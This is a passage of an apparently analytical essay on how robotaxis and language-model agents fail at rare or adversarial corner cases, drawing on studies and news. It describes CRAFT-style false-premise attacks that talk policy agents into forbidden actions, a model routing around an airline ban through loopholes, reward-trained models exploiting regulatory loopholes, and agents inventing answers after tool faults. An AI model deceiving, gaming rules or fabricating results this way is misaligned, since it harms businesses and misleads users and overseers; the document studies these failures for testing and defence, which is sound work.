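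No ordinary traffic rule covers a cone on a car's hood, and a cone almost never ends up there by accident. Cones usually stand on the road to mark a hazard or a closed lane, and Mission Local explains that both companies' cars treated them as a sign of an emergency. KQED's *SF activists protest immobilize driverless cars with traffic cones* reports that neither company answered when asked why cones disabled the cars. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether engineers wrote this reaction as a rule or the cars learned it.

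Stopping is a reasonable fallback if nobody is trying to cause it. Suppose an object lands on the hood once in a million trips, and each needless stop blocks a lane for 30 minutes. That averages about two thousandths of a second of blocked road per trip, which is worth accepting to avoid even a very rare injury. But someone can put a cone on the hood on any trip, and that trip then blocks a lane for the full 30 minutes.

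The fallback also served the protesters' goal of taking cars out of service. It would have been little use to someone trying to cause a collision, because it protects people from a moving car. The protesters needed no access to the software and did not have to deceive the sensors, since the cone was really there.

The regulators approved the expansion in August 2023 by three votes to one. General Motors gave up Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, while Waymo's fleet grew from a few hundred cars to about 3,000 by February 2026.

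Making the cars less cautious around cones in general would be risky, because Waymo's cars have also made the opposite mistake. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports a recall in June 2026 after several cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. In November, California barred Waymo from its freeways after two more incidents. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), three cars entered an active construction closure, and another tried to pass police officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo replied that the construction incidents had caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to resume service. It also paused freeway driving in its other markets.

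### Accidental: unlit traffic lights

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Drivers are supposed to treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then takes turns. They seldom need this rule, and they rarely have to apply it at one intersection after another.

Waymo's cars did have the rule, and the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day. But a car sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant and waited for the answer before proceeding. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution", and they had worked in smaller outages.

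Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the state regulator. Some signals were out by noon, but requests did not rise far above normal until about 5 p.m. Waymo suspended service at 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

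The whole fleet shared the remote assistants as a fallback. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that about 70 are on duty worldwide at any time. They give advice but do not drive the cars. Only a US-based team can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

An invented example shows how such a system can become overloaded. Suppose 600 cars share 60 assistants and each answer takes 30 seconds, so the assistants can give 120 answers a minute. On a normal day, each car asks for help about once an hour. That makes 10 requests a minute, which keeps five assistants busy, and chance alone would practically never raise the number to 120. Then the power fails, and every car has a new question after two minutes of driving. If answers were instant, the cars would send 300 requests a minute. The assistants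 can still answer only 120, so each car gets an answer once every five minutes and is stopped for three of them.

The stalled cars made other emergency work harder. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The agency cautions that its records were never meant to measure the effect of driverless cars, and that this effect is hard to separate from that of the outage.

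Waymo's hotline for police and firefighters was also overloaded while they were trying to clear the stalled cars. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. At a later city hearing, Waymo blamed the slow answers on the same surge in requests from its cars that had helped to stall them, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

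The surge does not explain every problem. Firefighters who reached the substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews, although Waymo reports no notable trouble at unlit signals in the first hours of the outage. The city recorded at least four incidents in which first responders moved Waymo cars, while Waymo knows of two.

Waymo refused on January 9 to tell the regulator how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). It disclosed the number of stops three weeks later.

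Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about unlit signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests. This reduces the assistants' workload, but the cars must then handle more unlit signals without their help.

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) covers the March city hearing. Waymo apologized and took responsibility for "communication gaps". It said it could bring in more assistants when demand rose and had improved staffing for major incidents, but it gave no figure for the additional staff. From July 2026, a state law required companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

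The changes for power cuts could not prepare the cars for every event that affects a whole district. On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some ran out of power and needed towing. On November 18, Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo had suspended service again after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

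### Accidental: stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and to remain stopped. The rule comes up far more often than a citywide power cut, but only on school days while children are getting on or off. In Austin, this happens mainly between 5:20 and 9:30 a.m. and between 3 and 7 p.m., and the school district asked Waymo not to operate during those hours. A fleet that drives four million miles a week will encounter the situation regularly, even if a single car seldom does.

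In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October. By late November, the Austin school district had documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

Waymo found a software problem that could make a car slow down or stop for a school bus and then continue. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company updated the software on November 17 and believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. Waymo refused to suspend service during school hours. In December it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles, which for a software fault means updating the software.

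A shortage of training examples may not have been the cause. The recall covers software from a version released on August 20, 2025, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. That suggests an update introduced the fault or made it worse. But the school year was starting around then, which could have exposed an older fault.

Waymo's cars kept illegally passing school buses after the update. Waymo tested its software on the Austin school district's buses in December, but the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026).

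In one of these cases, the human fallback failed in a different way. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) says that on January 12, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

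There was no sign of a backlog in this case. The car had stopped as the law required, then moved again because a person gave it a wrong answer. When the Office of Senator Markey surveyed the industry, every company claimed its cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. The office considers this incident a reason to doubt that claim. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop, so Waymo's cars could be better than human drivers at this task, as the company believes, and still break the law repeatedly.

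On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete. This is hard to reconcile with Austin's early figures, in which 19 of the first 24 cases came before the end of that month. Either many more cases followed or the agency is counting differently. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports Waymo's reply that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. This is encouraging, but a car can pass a bus illegally without receiving a citation.

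### Why roads are harder to defend than games

The rules of Go are complete, so KataGo can apply them to search ahead. Traffic law is much less complete: it covers what a driver should do at an unlit signal, but not how long a car should wait for a remote assistant or what it should do about a cone on its hood. Developers test driving policies in simulators, but they cannot list every situation in advance, and driving has no final score that would reveal a mistake.

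Search also protects each copy of KataGo separately, so a difficult position in one game does not leave less search for games on other computers. But Waymo's cars share one group of assistants, so a car can lose its fallback because other cars need help.

Cars that run the same software are also likely to make the same mistake at the same time. If each of 800 cars had an independent 1% chance of stalling in an hour, about eight would stall, and 100 stalled cars would be practically impossible. But a power cut puts all of them in the same situation at once, so many can stall together. They can then block each other, as Stanford CIS notes some robotaxis did during the outage. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately.

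Average safety figures can miss this kind of failure. Waymo reports 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in San Francisco, which is a large benefit if the comparison is fair, but crash rates don't count a stalled car that delays an ambulance. San Francisco has asked the state to require emergency plans that companies test with local agencies and expand as their fleets grow. KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* (2026) reports that a federal bill announced in July 2026 would let officials keep driverless cars out of an area during an emergency. In response, Waymo said it supports a federal framework and standard procedures for working with first responders.

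## Written policies: corner cases in the rules given to language-model agents

A company that uses a language-model agent for customer service writes the agent's rules itself, whereas a driverless-car company cannot rewrite traffic law. The agent's rules form a *written policy*, a document in ordinary language that sets out, for example, who may cancel a flight and when a purchase qualifies for a refund. The agent also has tools for looking up and changing records, which work correctly in the cases below. It talks to a customer who may want more than the policy allows.

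*PolicyGuide* (2026) says that τ²-bench, a common test of such agents, includes some tasks where the agent has to refuse and others where it has to make the correct change, so an agent cannot pass by refusing everyone.

### A refund that two clauses allow

In this invented case, a shop's written policy has two clauses:

- A customer may return an item for a refund within 30 days of delivery.
- A customer may exchange an item for another size within 90 days of delivery. The replacement counts as a new delivery.

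A customer wants a refund for a coat delivered 80 days ago, which the first clause rules out. So the customer exchanges the coat for a larger one and returns that one for a refund the day after it arrives. The shop only wanted to give people time to try on the new size, but together the clauses allow a refund about 120 days after the original delivery, or even later with further exchanges. Few ordinary customers would do this, so the shop may not notice the problem until someone reads the clauses closely.

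If the written policy has nothing else on the subject, an agent that pays the refund has followed it correctly, and the shop needs to change the wording. But suppose a separate document specifies that the refund period always runs from the first delivery. An agent that never sees this document will still pay the refund. An agent that has it may misread it, for example by taking "first delivery" to mean the first delivery of the larger coat. Or it may read the clause correctly but apply it to false facts, because it accepts the customer's claim that the original coat arrived last week and ignores the order record.

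The shop loses the same amount in every case, and a test that only records whether the agent paid cannot tell them apart.

### Talking an agent past a clause it has

*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) tested agents whose instructions contained the whole written policy. Its attack system, CRAFT, also has the policy. One language model identifies the clauses that block a request. Another suggests a false premise that would make the request acceptable, and a third lists true facts to avoid mentioning. A fourth talks to the agent and repeats the premise if the agent resists.

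In one example, a customer wants to move a flight by two days because his wife has died, but the written policy forbids changes to his basic economy ticket. The agent refused when a simulated customer simply asked for the change. When CRAFT played the customer, the agent looked up the booking but still accepted the false premise that the ticket was in another class, and changed the flight.

The airline tasks came from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. To find tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden, the researchers ran an agent without a written policy, compared its actions with the correct ones, and checked the differences by hand. They kept 20 of the 50 tasks and ran each attack four times per task. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the specific forbidden action. The table shows the results with GPT-4o as both attacker and agent.

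| Attacker's method | Success per attempt | At least one success in four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 70% | 85% |
| Emotional pressure | 50% | 65% |
| Fake instruction replacing the written policy | 47.5% | 70% |
| Repeating the request | 47.5% | 65% |
| Ordinary simulated customer | 42.5% | 60% |
| General-purpose jailbreak | 35% | 50% |

The ordinary customer got the forbidden action 42.5% of the time, so much of the weakness was there without any special attack. Knowing the written policy helped CRAFT considerably. Its success rate fell to 55% without the step that picks out the relevant clauses, and to about 47% without the false premises. Leaving out the list of facts to avoid lowered it by only 2.5 points, or two conversations out of 80, which is too few to show that the list helped.

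The test may contain errors. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page, part of a public leaderboard for AI agents, reports known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including some where the answer key contradicts the written policy, for instance by including flight cancellations that the policy forbids. Nakash and colleagues inspected their 20 tasks by hand, but these may still include some of the faulty ones.

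They also tried three defenses on five models. Without any defense, CRAFT succeeded in about 68% of attempts on average. Telling the agent that the written policy outranks the customer reduced this only to 64%, repeating the whole policy before each reply reduced it to 57%, and repeating only the relevant clauses reduced it to 51%. Repeating the relevant clauses worked best for GPT-4o, where the rate fell from 70% to 36%, but did not help DeepSeek-V3 at all. Given four attempts at each task, CRAFT still succeeded at least once on 76% of tasks on average.

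The reminders repeated clauses the agents already had, so ignorance of the rules cannot explain the original failures. But the reminders may work less well in practice. Nakash and colleagues prepared them in advance for each task, apparently from a description of what the customer really wanted. A company would have to work that out from a conversation in which the customer may be hiding it.

A simpler rule was easier to enforce. In 30 retail tasks, the agent had to verify a secret code before changing an order, and the tool for checking codes always reported a failure. CRAFT succeeded in only 2.5% of attempts against GPT-4o, but in 32% against Qwen2.5. This rule has no exceptions for an attacker to invoke, and the agent can check it with one tool call, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

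### Newer models

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in a simulated shop. Every forbidden request breaks a rule in the agent's written policy. The attacker cannot see the policy and has to learn its limits from the agent's replies. Failure rates ranged from 28% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 48% for Mistral-Large-3.

These rates overstate how often the attacker won. In some tasks, the customer asks for a permitted alternative after the attack fails, and an agent that does not complete that request also fails the task. The researchers count these failures because an agent that has become suspicious may refuse legitimate requests too.

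In tests, two safeguards that can block a change before it happens lowered the average failure rate by only 8 and 9 points. One uses fixed checks in ordinary code, and the other has a second language model review the conversation. The fixed checks cannot detect a violation that is evident only from what the customer said.

When the customer first made an unrelated, legitimate request, the agents' average failure rate rose by 17 points to 56%. Resending the whole written policy just before the attack did not help the two models tested. This differs from the earlier result with reminders, perhaps because those came before every reply. All the tasks in Hashemi Rad and colleagues' test derive from 17 basic scenarios, so the results may not apply to other businesses.

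### Rules the agent does not think to check

A rule can also be missing from the agent's instructions. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop run by agents built on the company's Claude models, including a shopkeeper and a manager. An engineer asked whether the shop would agree to a contract for a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither agent objected. The manager looked up suppliers and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the two sides settling any difference from the January price.

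Another employee then pointed out the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, and the manager canceled the plan. Neither agent had raised the question of whether the plan was legal. Anthropic describes the act as banning such contracts, but its text refers to onion contracts made on a board of trade or under the board's rules, so it may not cover a private deal in an office.

Very few purchases involve this law, and nothing about onions suggests that a special rule applies to them. The act is a well-known curiosity, so it was probably in the models' training text, and they may have failed to recall it at the right moment. This was a single episode, and it cost the shop nothing.

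Banks present a similar problem on a larger scale, because the relevant clause may be in any of hundreds of documents. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) simulates a bank with 698 internal policy documents. In some of its tasks, the request meets every condition except one. For example, it may involve a withdrawal limit $10 over the cap or come before a 48-hour waiting period has ended.

Gemini 3.6 Flash handled 64.5% of the fraud attempts safely when its search tool supplied the relevant documents, and 51.0% when it had to find them itself. This suggests that the model sometimes failed because it didn't find the right clause. But each figure comes from a single run, and only 21 of the 107 tasks specify which documents the agent needs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Even with help searching, the model failed more than a third of the tasks, so finding the clause was only part of the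 difficulty.

### An airline policy with a way around its own ban

The ban on changing basic economy tickets also appears in τ²-bench, where Claude Opus 4.5 found ways around it that the written policy seemed to allow. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model describes two. In one, the model canceled the ticket and booked a new one for the desired date, reasoning that this was not a "modification". In the other, it upgraded the customer's cabin class, which the policy allowed even for basic economy, and then changed the flight, which was allowed in the new class. It could then move the customer back to the original class.

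Nobody had asked the model to look for such routes. It seems to have been trying to help customers in difficulty, and in one case it wrote "This is heartbreaking" in its reasoning.

The grading counted these solutions as failures because the expected response was a refusal. The model scored 70.1% on the original airline tasks and 87.8% on a version that Anthropic had corrected. The loopholes explain only part of this gap, because the corrections also fixed other faults. Claude Opus 4.1, an earlier model, improved almost as much, from 63% to 77.9%.

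An airline might not mind the second route, since the customer pays the difference in fare for the upgrade. But if customers can downgrade afterward, the ban prevents very little. Anthropic found that the model stopped using these routes when the written policy stated that its purpose was to rule out every way of changing the flight. This is good evidence that the wording was at fault. GPT-4o in the earlier example broke a clear rule after accepting a false premise. Claude Opus 4.5 got the same result for the customer through permitted steps, so a customer who knew about such a route would not need to deceive anyone.

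### Rediscovering loopholes in real regulations

Laws and regulations have loopholes too, and legislators and regulators often close them only after people have used them. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether a model would find such loopholes if it was rewarded for good results under the rules. Their benchmark, SocioHack, has 72 simulated settings in three subsets:

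- **Historical** (32 settings) uses real regulations with the amendments that closed known loopholes removed.
- **Synthetic** (20 settings) uses new rules that a language model wrote around planted loopholes and people then checked.
- **Fictional** (20 settings) moves each synthetic setting to an invented world, such as a magical academy, but keeps the same structure.

The main experiments used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B-A3B. The model read the rules and the scoring system, then wrote plans to earn a high score. It was not told to look for loopholes. A second language model predicted what each plan would do and scored the result. When a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against it before the next round. Each setting had ten rounds of six plans.

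A plan counts as a rediscovery if a judge model classifies it as exploiting a weakness that a real amendment later closed. On the historical subset, the trained model's plans matched 61.25% of the amendments (the *recall*), and 90.85% of the plans matched at least one amendment (the *precision*). The judge agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. It sometimes mistakenly counted plans that only did what the amendment requires.

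The model may have remembered some of these cases, since news reports and forums had discussed the loopholes. Comparing it with the same model before training, with both given the same total number of plans, helps show what the training added.

| Subset | Recall after training | Recall without training |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | 61.25% | 53.75% |
| Synthetic | 51.95% | 44.15% |
| Fictional | 52.10% | 60.60% |

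The untrained model already found more than half of the historical loopholes, so training added only 7.5 points. The untrained model did even better in the fictional settings, where it could not rely on familiar names. It can therefore find some loopholes from the rules alone. But planted loopholes may be easier to find than real ones, so the comparison does not show how much memory contributed to the historical result.

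One of the trained model's plans looks partly memorized. For airline tickets, it recommended "hidden city" ticketing, in which a traveler books a connecting flight and gets off at the connection. It also recommended booking in a browser's private mode, a familiar travel tip. The judge matched this plan to nine of the ten amendments for that setting, so a plan that combines many known tricks can raise recall considerably.

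Liu and colleagues also report that models often refused when asked outright to find a loophole, but almost never when asked to earn a high score. In longer runs of 100 rounds on five of the historical regulations, the model kept finding loopholes as the rules against earlier ones accumulated. Many of the new rules banned only the visible method, so later plans could follow them and still exploit the underlying weakness.

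## Software tools: errors, odd return values and changing state

In most of the customer-service tests, the tools worked correctly and the rules or the customer caused the problems. But an agent with clear rules and an honest customer can still fail when a tool behaves unusually, and agents often get little practice with such behavior in training.

### One tool call, from request to result

In this invented example, an agent has to keep 200 tires in a bicycle shop's storeroom. It asks a stock tool how many tires are on each shelf, adds up the numbers and orders the shortfall from a supplier.

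Problems can start before the agent sends a request, if the documentation describes the stock tool wrongly, for instance by saying that it counts single tires when it counts pairs. The tool may then reject the request because the agent has sent too many that minute or its login has expired. If the request does go through, the tool may return only the first 50 shelves, yesterday's numbers or an empty list. The owner may also order tires by phone while the agent is adding up, so the shop ends up with too many.

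A fault that is harmless at one step can do damage at another. If the stock tool times out, the agent can retry. If the ordering tool times out, the order may have gone through anyway, and a retry may buy the tires twice.

| Stage | Unusual behavior | What the agent receives | Sensible reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Documentation does not match the tool | An error, or a result that means something else | Compare the result with what the documentation promises |
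| Request | Rate limit, locked database or short outage | An error | Wait and repeat the call |
| Request | Missing permission or expired login | An error | Report it, or use another permitted source |
| Waiting | Timeout | Nothing | Before repeating a call that changes something, find out whether it took effect |
| Result | Partial success or truncated data | A normal-looking but incomplete result | Compare it with the expected amount |
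| Result | Empty result | An empty list | Don't treat missing information as a "no" |
| Result | Changed format | Renamed fields or a different type of value | Check the fields before using them |
| Result | Wrong or outdated value | A normal-looking result | Check its date or a second source |
| Result | Success message for a change that never happened | "Success" | Read the record again |
| Next action | State has changed since the check | Nothing | Check again just before acting |

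*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) examines which of these faults developers meet, using discussions from 1,774 public repositories of tools that agents reach through MCP. A language model sorted 57,240 discussions and found about 14,800 failures. In 70% of these the tool returned an explicit error, in 18% it returned a wrong or invalid value, and in 10% it responded late or not at all. Silent faults are probably more common than these figures suggest, because developers don't report wrong values they haven't noticed.

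### Agents that invent answers

*Fault injection* means deliberately making a tool fail to see how the agent reacts. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) introduces a test environment called RetryRealistic. It has eight tools, including ones for reading files, querying databases and requesting web data, and 30 tasks that need two to seven tool calls. The researchers injected nine types of fault. Three, including a locked database, cleared up in half of the retries. The other six persisted, but every task had another route to the correct answer.

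Four agents went through 2,100 runs with a fault. A separate language model compared each final answer with the known correct one and classified it as a correct answer, an honest failure (for example, reporting that the data were unavailable), or an invented answer, which stated wrong or unsupported values as fact.

| Model | Correct | Honest failure | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |
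| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |

Invented answers are the most harmful outcome because they look like success. In one run, the tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows", but the correct figure was $48,750.

Incomplete results like this one led to invented answers in 38% of runs, more than any other fault. The rate was about 15% when the agent lacked permission to read a file and 6% when a database was locked. The true rate for incomplete results is probably higher than 38%, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it was triggered, for instance when the result had only one row to begin with.

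Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. By their calculation, it explains 1.6 times as much of the variation in invented answers as the model does, but both shares are small (about 6% and 4%), and a different choice of four models could change the comparison. In a follow-up experiment that supports the conclusion better, the researchers kept the task, the tool and the timing of the fault the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents invented answers in 35% of runs after a misleading partial result, about 20% after an empty one and 16% after a plain refusal. For DeepSeek-V4, the rate fell from 25% after a partial result to zero after a refusal, but for Llama-3.1-8B it fell only from 37% to 33%.

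In runs with a lasting fault, agents that retried more invented answers less often. Those that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times invented answers 7% of the time, compared with 21% for those that repeated it once or not at all. When a call returned incomplete or garbled data, agents hardly ever repeated it. They accepted the result at once and built their answer on it. Repeating the call would not have restored the missing rows, but an agent that had noticed the gap could have used another source or reported it.

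When the researchers stopped the agents from reasoning in writing before they acted, the share of invented answers rose from 17% to 26%, while the share of correct answers stayed the same. Adding an instruction never to invent a value lowered the share of invented answers from 17% to 14%. The instruction did not help when results were incomplete, because an agent that treats its data as complete has no reason to apply it.

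A wrong value can also enter through the agent's request to a tool. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, replaced one argument of an agent's first tool call with a valid but wrong one, such as Manchester instead of London, so the tool returned correct data for the wrong request. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with and without the change, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52% to 75%. The error rate was high even without the change, partly because the agents' instructions did not show the format of the tools' arguments. A panel of language-model judges scoring the same pairs put the increase at only 2.5 points. The judges compared the answers with reference texts that mostly described the task, so they could not detect that a temperature was for the wrong city.

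### A monitor that checks the answer

Kaynar and colleagues also tested a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as a monitor. After an error appears, the monitor reviews each step and can send the agent a correction, for instance when the agent keeps repeating a call that cannot succeed. The monitor also examines the final answer.

At first, the researchers simply asked the model whether an answer was invented. Of its 118 rejections, 46 hit wrong answers and 39 hit correct ones. They then moved most of the checking into ordinary code:

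1. If the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, the code recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved.
2. Otherwise, the code looks for the answer's main values in the tool results and rejects the answer if none of them appears there.
3. If the answer contains no value that the code can check, the agent has to restate it.
4. The language model checks only whether the answer addresses a different question from the one in the task.

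When the monitor rejects an answer, it gives advice, and the agent may revise the answer once. With the monitor, correct answers rose from 46% to 56% of runs and invented ones fell from 17% to 11%. Claude Haiku 4.5, however, gave fewer correct answers as well as fewer invented ones. In an average run, the agent took 11 steps and the monitor made 6.4 calls to its own model.

The monitor helped least with the most dangerous fault, incomplete results, where the rate of invented answers fell only from 38% to 32%. A truncated result contains no error to trigger the monitor, which took no action in 224 of these 324 runs. Recalculating the total doesn't help either, because adding up the same half of the rows gives the same wrong total every time.

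A monitor can look useful just because it makes the agent answer less often. Gurram tested one that withheld suspicious answers according to fixed rules, and found that it did no better than withholding the same number of answers at random. The monitor in RetryRealistic did more than withhold answers, since the number of correct answers rose.

### Do larger models cope better?

Iannillo and colleagues built MCP-Injector, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and injects each kind of fault in proportion to its share of the failure reports they collected. If two thirds of the reports describe a lasting error message, about two thirds of the faults it selects will be of that kind.

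The experiment ran two models from the same family, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in each of three agent frameworks. Each combination attempted 25 tasks three times under three conditions, for a total of 1,350 runs. One condition injected faults. The other two injected none, to check that the program itself did not disturb the agents. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 on a ten-point scale when faults were injected.

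The researchers then compared what share of its fault-free score each model kept. They found no advantage for the larger model and conclude that, for these two models, scale "does not purchase fault tolerance". But the experiment could easily have missed a large effect in either direction. The estimated difference between the models was close to zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to +0.37, and the agents kept only about 0.40 of their scores on average.

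With faults, the larger model also finished fewer runs than the smaller one (91% compared with 96%), but about half of that gap was there without faults. In RetryRealistic, the larger Llama model gave more correct answers and fewer invented ones than the smaller model. But that comparison is of final results, so the larger model may be better at the tasks without being any better at handling faults.

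The frameworks seemed to matter more than model size, but this result is also uncertain because the agents met different numbers of faults. Agents under one framework met 8.6 per run, while those under the other two met about two because they called tools less often. In 12% of the runs that should have had a fault, none occurred, in some cases because the agent answered from memory. One agent did a set of unit conversions without using a tool and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task.

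Choosing test faults by how often developers report them can leave rare failures untested, just as training on situations at their ordinary frequencies can leave them out. Only nine of the 1,905 faults that MCP-Injector produced were short-lived or intermittent, far too few to learn anything about them. MCP-Injector also cannot truncate results or omit part of them, the fault that led to most of the invented answers in RetryRealistic.

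### The same error in a different place

How an agent reacts to an error message can depend on where in the conversation it appears. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested this with 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. The errors were of three kinds, each with a different correct response. After a dropped connection, the agent should repeat the call. If the message names a wrong argument, the agent should correct the argument. If the agent lacks permission, it should stop and tell the user.

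An error normally reaches the model as the result of its tool call. When errors arrived this way, five of the first six models retried a call after a temporary failure in at most 37% of cases, and one of the five never did. When Woo and colleagues instead removed the failed call from the conversation and described the error in a note attached to the user's request, the same five models almost always retried or corrected the call as appropriate.

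But removing the failed call also made Llama-3.1-8B keep calling tools after errors it could not fix. Even with "Do not call any tool again" added, it did not stop in any of 60 cases. When the researchers put the note in a new user message after the failed exchange, the model stopped in 59 of 60. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly in 95% of cases with the ordinary error message, in 2% with the failed call removed, and in 100% when the call remained and the note followed in a new message. Models outside the Llama family did about equally well with either form of the note.

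Woo and colleagues built the last form into a program that detects errors and adds the note automatically. On ToolMaze, a public test, it raised success after explicit errors by 14 points for small models and 11 for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on another test, which also included silently corrupted data. The program attached the right advice to only 30% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, so better detection might help more.

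Another test used a coding agent whose data source refused access. Without the note, the agent reported the problem in seven of 12 runs and wrote a file of invented results in the other five. With the note, it reported the problem in all 12. These runs cover only six tasks and two models.

Advice to retry can cause harm if the call pays for something or changes a record, as in the tire example. The experiments used read-only tools and benchmark tools, and did not measure this risk. They show that a test result applies to a model and its framework together, because another framework may present the same error differently.

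### How testers look for such cases

Mismatches between a tool and its documentation are among the easier problems to search for, because a tester can compare the documentation with what the tool does. *ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) reports that documentation often contains too much information, too little or the wrong information. Its method uses *fuzzing*, the automatic generation of many varied inputs to find ones that cause a failure. The inputs are requests in ordinary language, like those a user might make, and the method looks for ones that crash the tool or lead the agent to a wrong answer. In their paper on recovering from tool failures, Vuddanti and colleagues report that *ToolFuzz* found over 20 times as many documentation-related failures as simpler prompting methods, across 32 LangChain tools and 35 custom ones.

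Testers also need to know which cases they have not tried. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, defines several measures of this. One is *boundary coverage*, which concerns extreme values of a tool's arguments, such as an empty list or the highest permitted number:

C_boundary = |B_tested| / |B|

Here B is the set of all boundaries, where a boundary is one argument of one tool together with that argument's lowest and highest values. B_tested contains the boundaries for which at least one test run called the tool with a value at or near the lowest or highest.

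Suppose a booking tool accepts one to nine passengers, a date up to 330 days ahead and a price limit of up to $10,000. If every test books one passenger for next month with a limit of $500, the tests have covered one boundary of three, or 33%. Under this definition, a call near either extreme seems to be enough, so the tests could cover the passenger boundary without ever trying nine passengers. The measure is also based only on what the agent sends, so tests could reach 100% without the tool ever returning an incomplete result.

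Another of Bhardwaj's measures estimates how many sequences of actions the tests have not yet seen. It borrows a formula that ecologists use to estimate the number of species in an area:

estimated total = *d* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

If tests produce 40 different sequences (*d*), 20 of them exactly once (*f*₁) and five exactly twice (*f*₂), the estimated total is *d* + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) = 40 + 400/10 = 80, so the tests have covered about half. Many sequences that appear only once suggest that more remain to be found. But the estimate assumes that future runs will resemble the tests, so it can't account for sequences that occur only when someone deliberately causes them.

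Bhardwaj combines five coverage measures by multiplying them and taking the fifth root, so that one neglected area lowers the result sharply. Tests that score 0.9 on four measures and 0.1 on the fifth get 0.58 overall, while an ordinary average would give 0.74.

To find the cause of a failure, Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, change one thing at a time. Their program records a normal run with all the tools' responses, then runs the agent again with one of those responses altered. If the agent then makes a call that has no recorded response, the real tool responds. The tester can apply a possible fix and repeat the run with exactly the same fault.

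Mazumder and Lia tested five agents on 120 scenarios with 12 types of fault. The best agent passed 105 scenarios and the worst 77. Averaged over the agents, the results for the three groups of faults were:

| Group of faults | Examples | Scenarios passed, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tool failures | Timeout, refused permission, changed format | 36.8 |
| Silent data problems | Outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty results | 19.0 |
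| Security attacks | Planted command, false claim, attempt to extract data | 36.8 |

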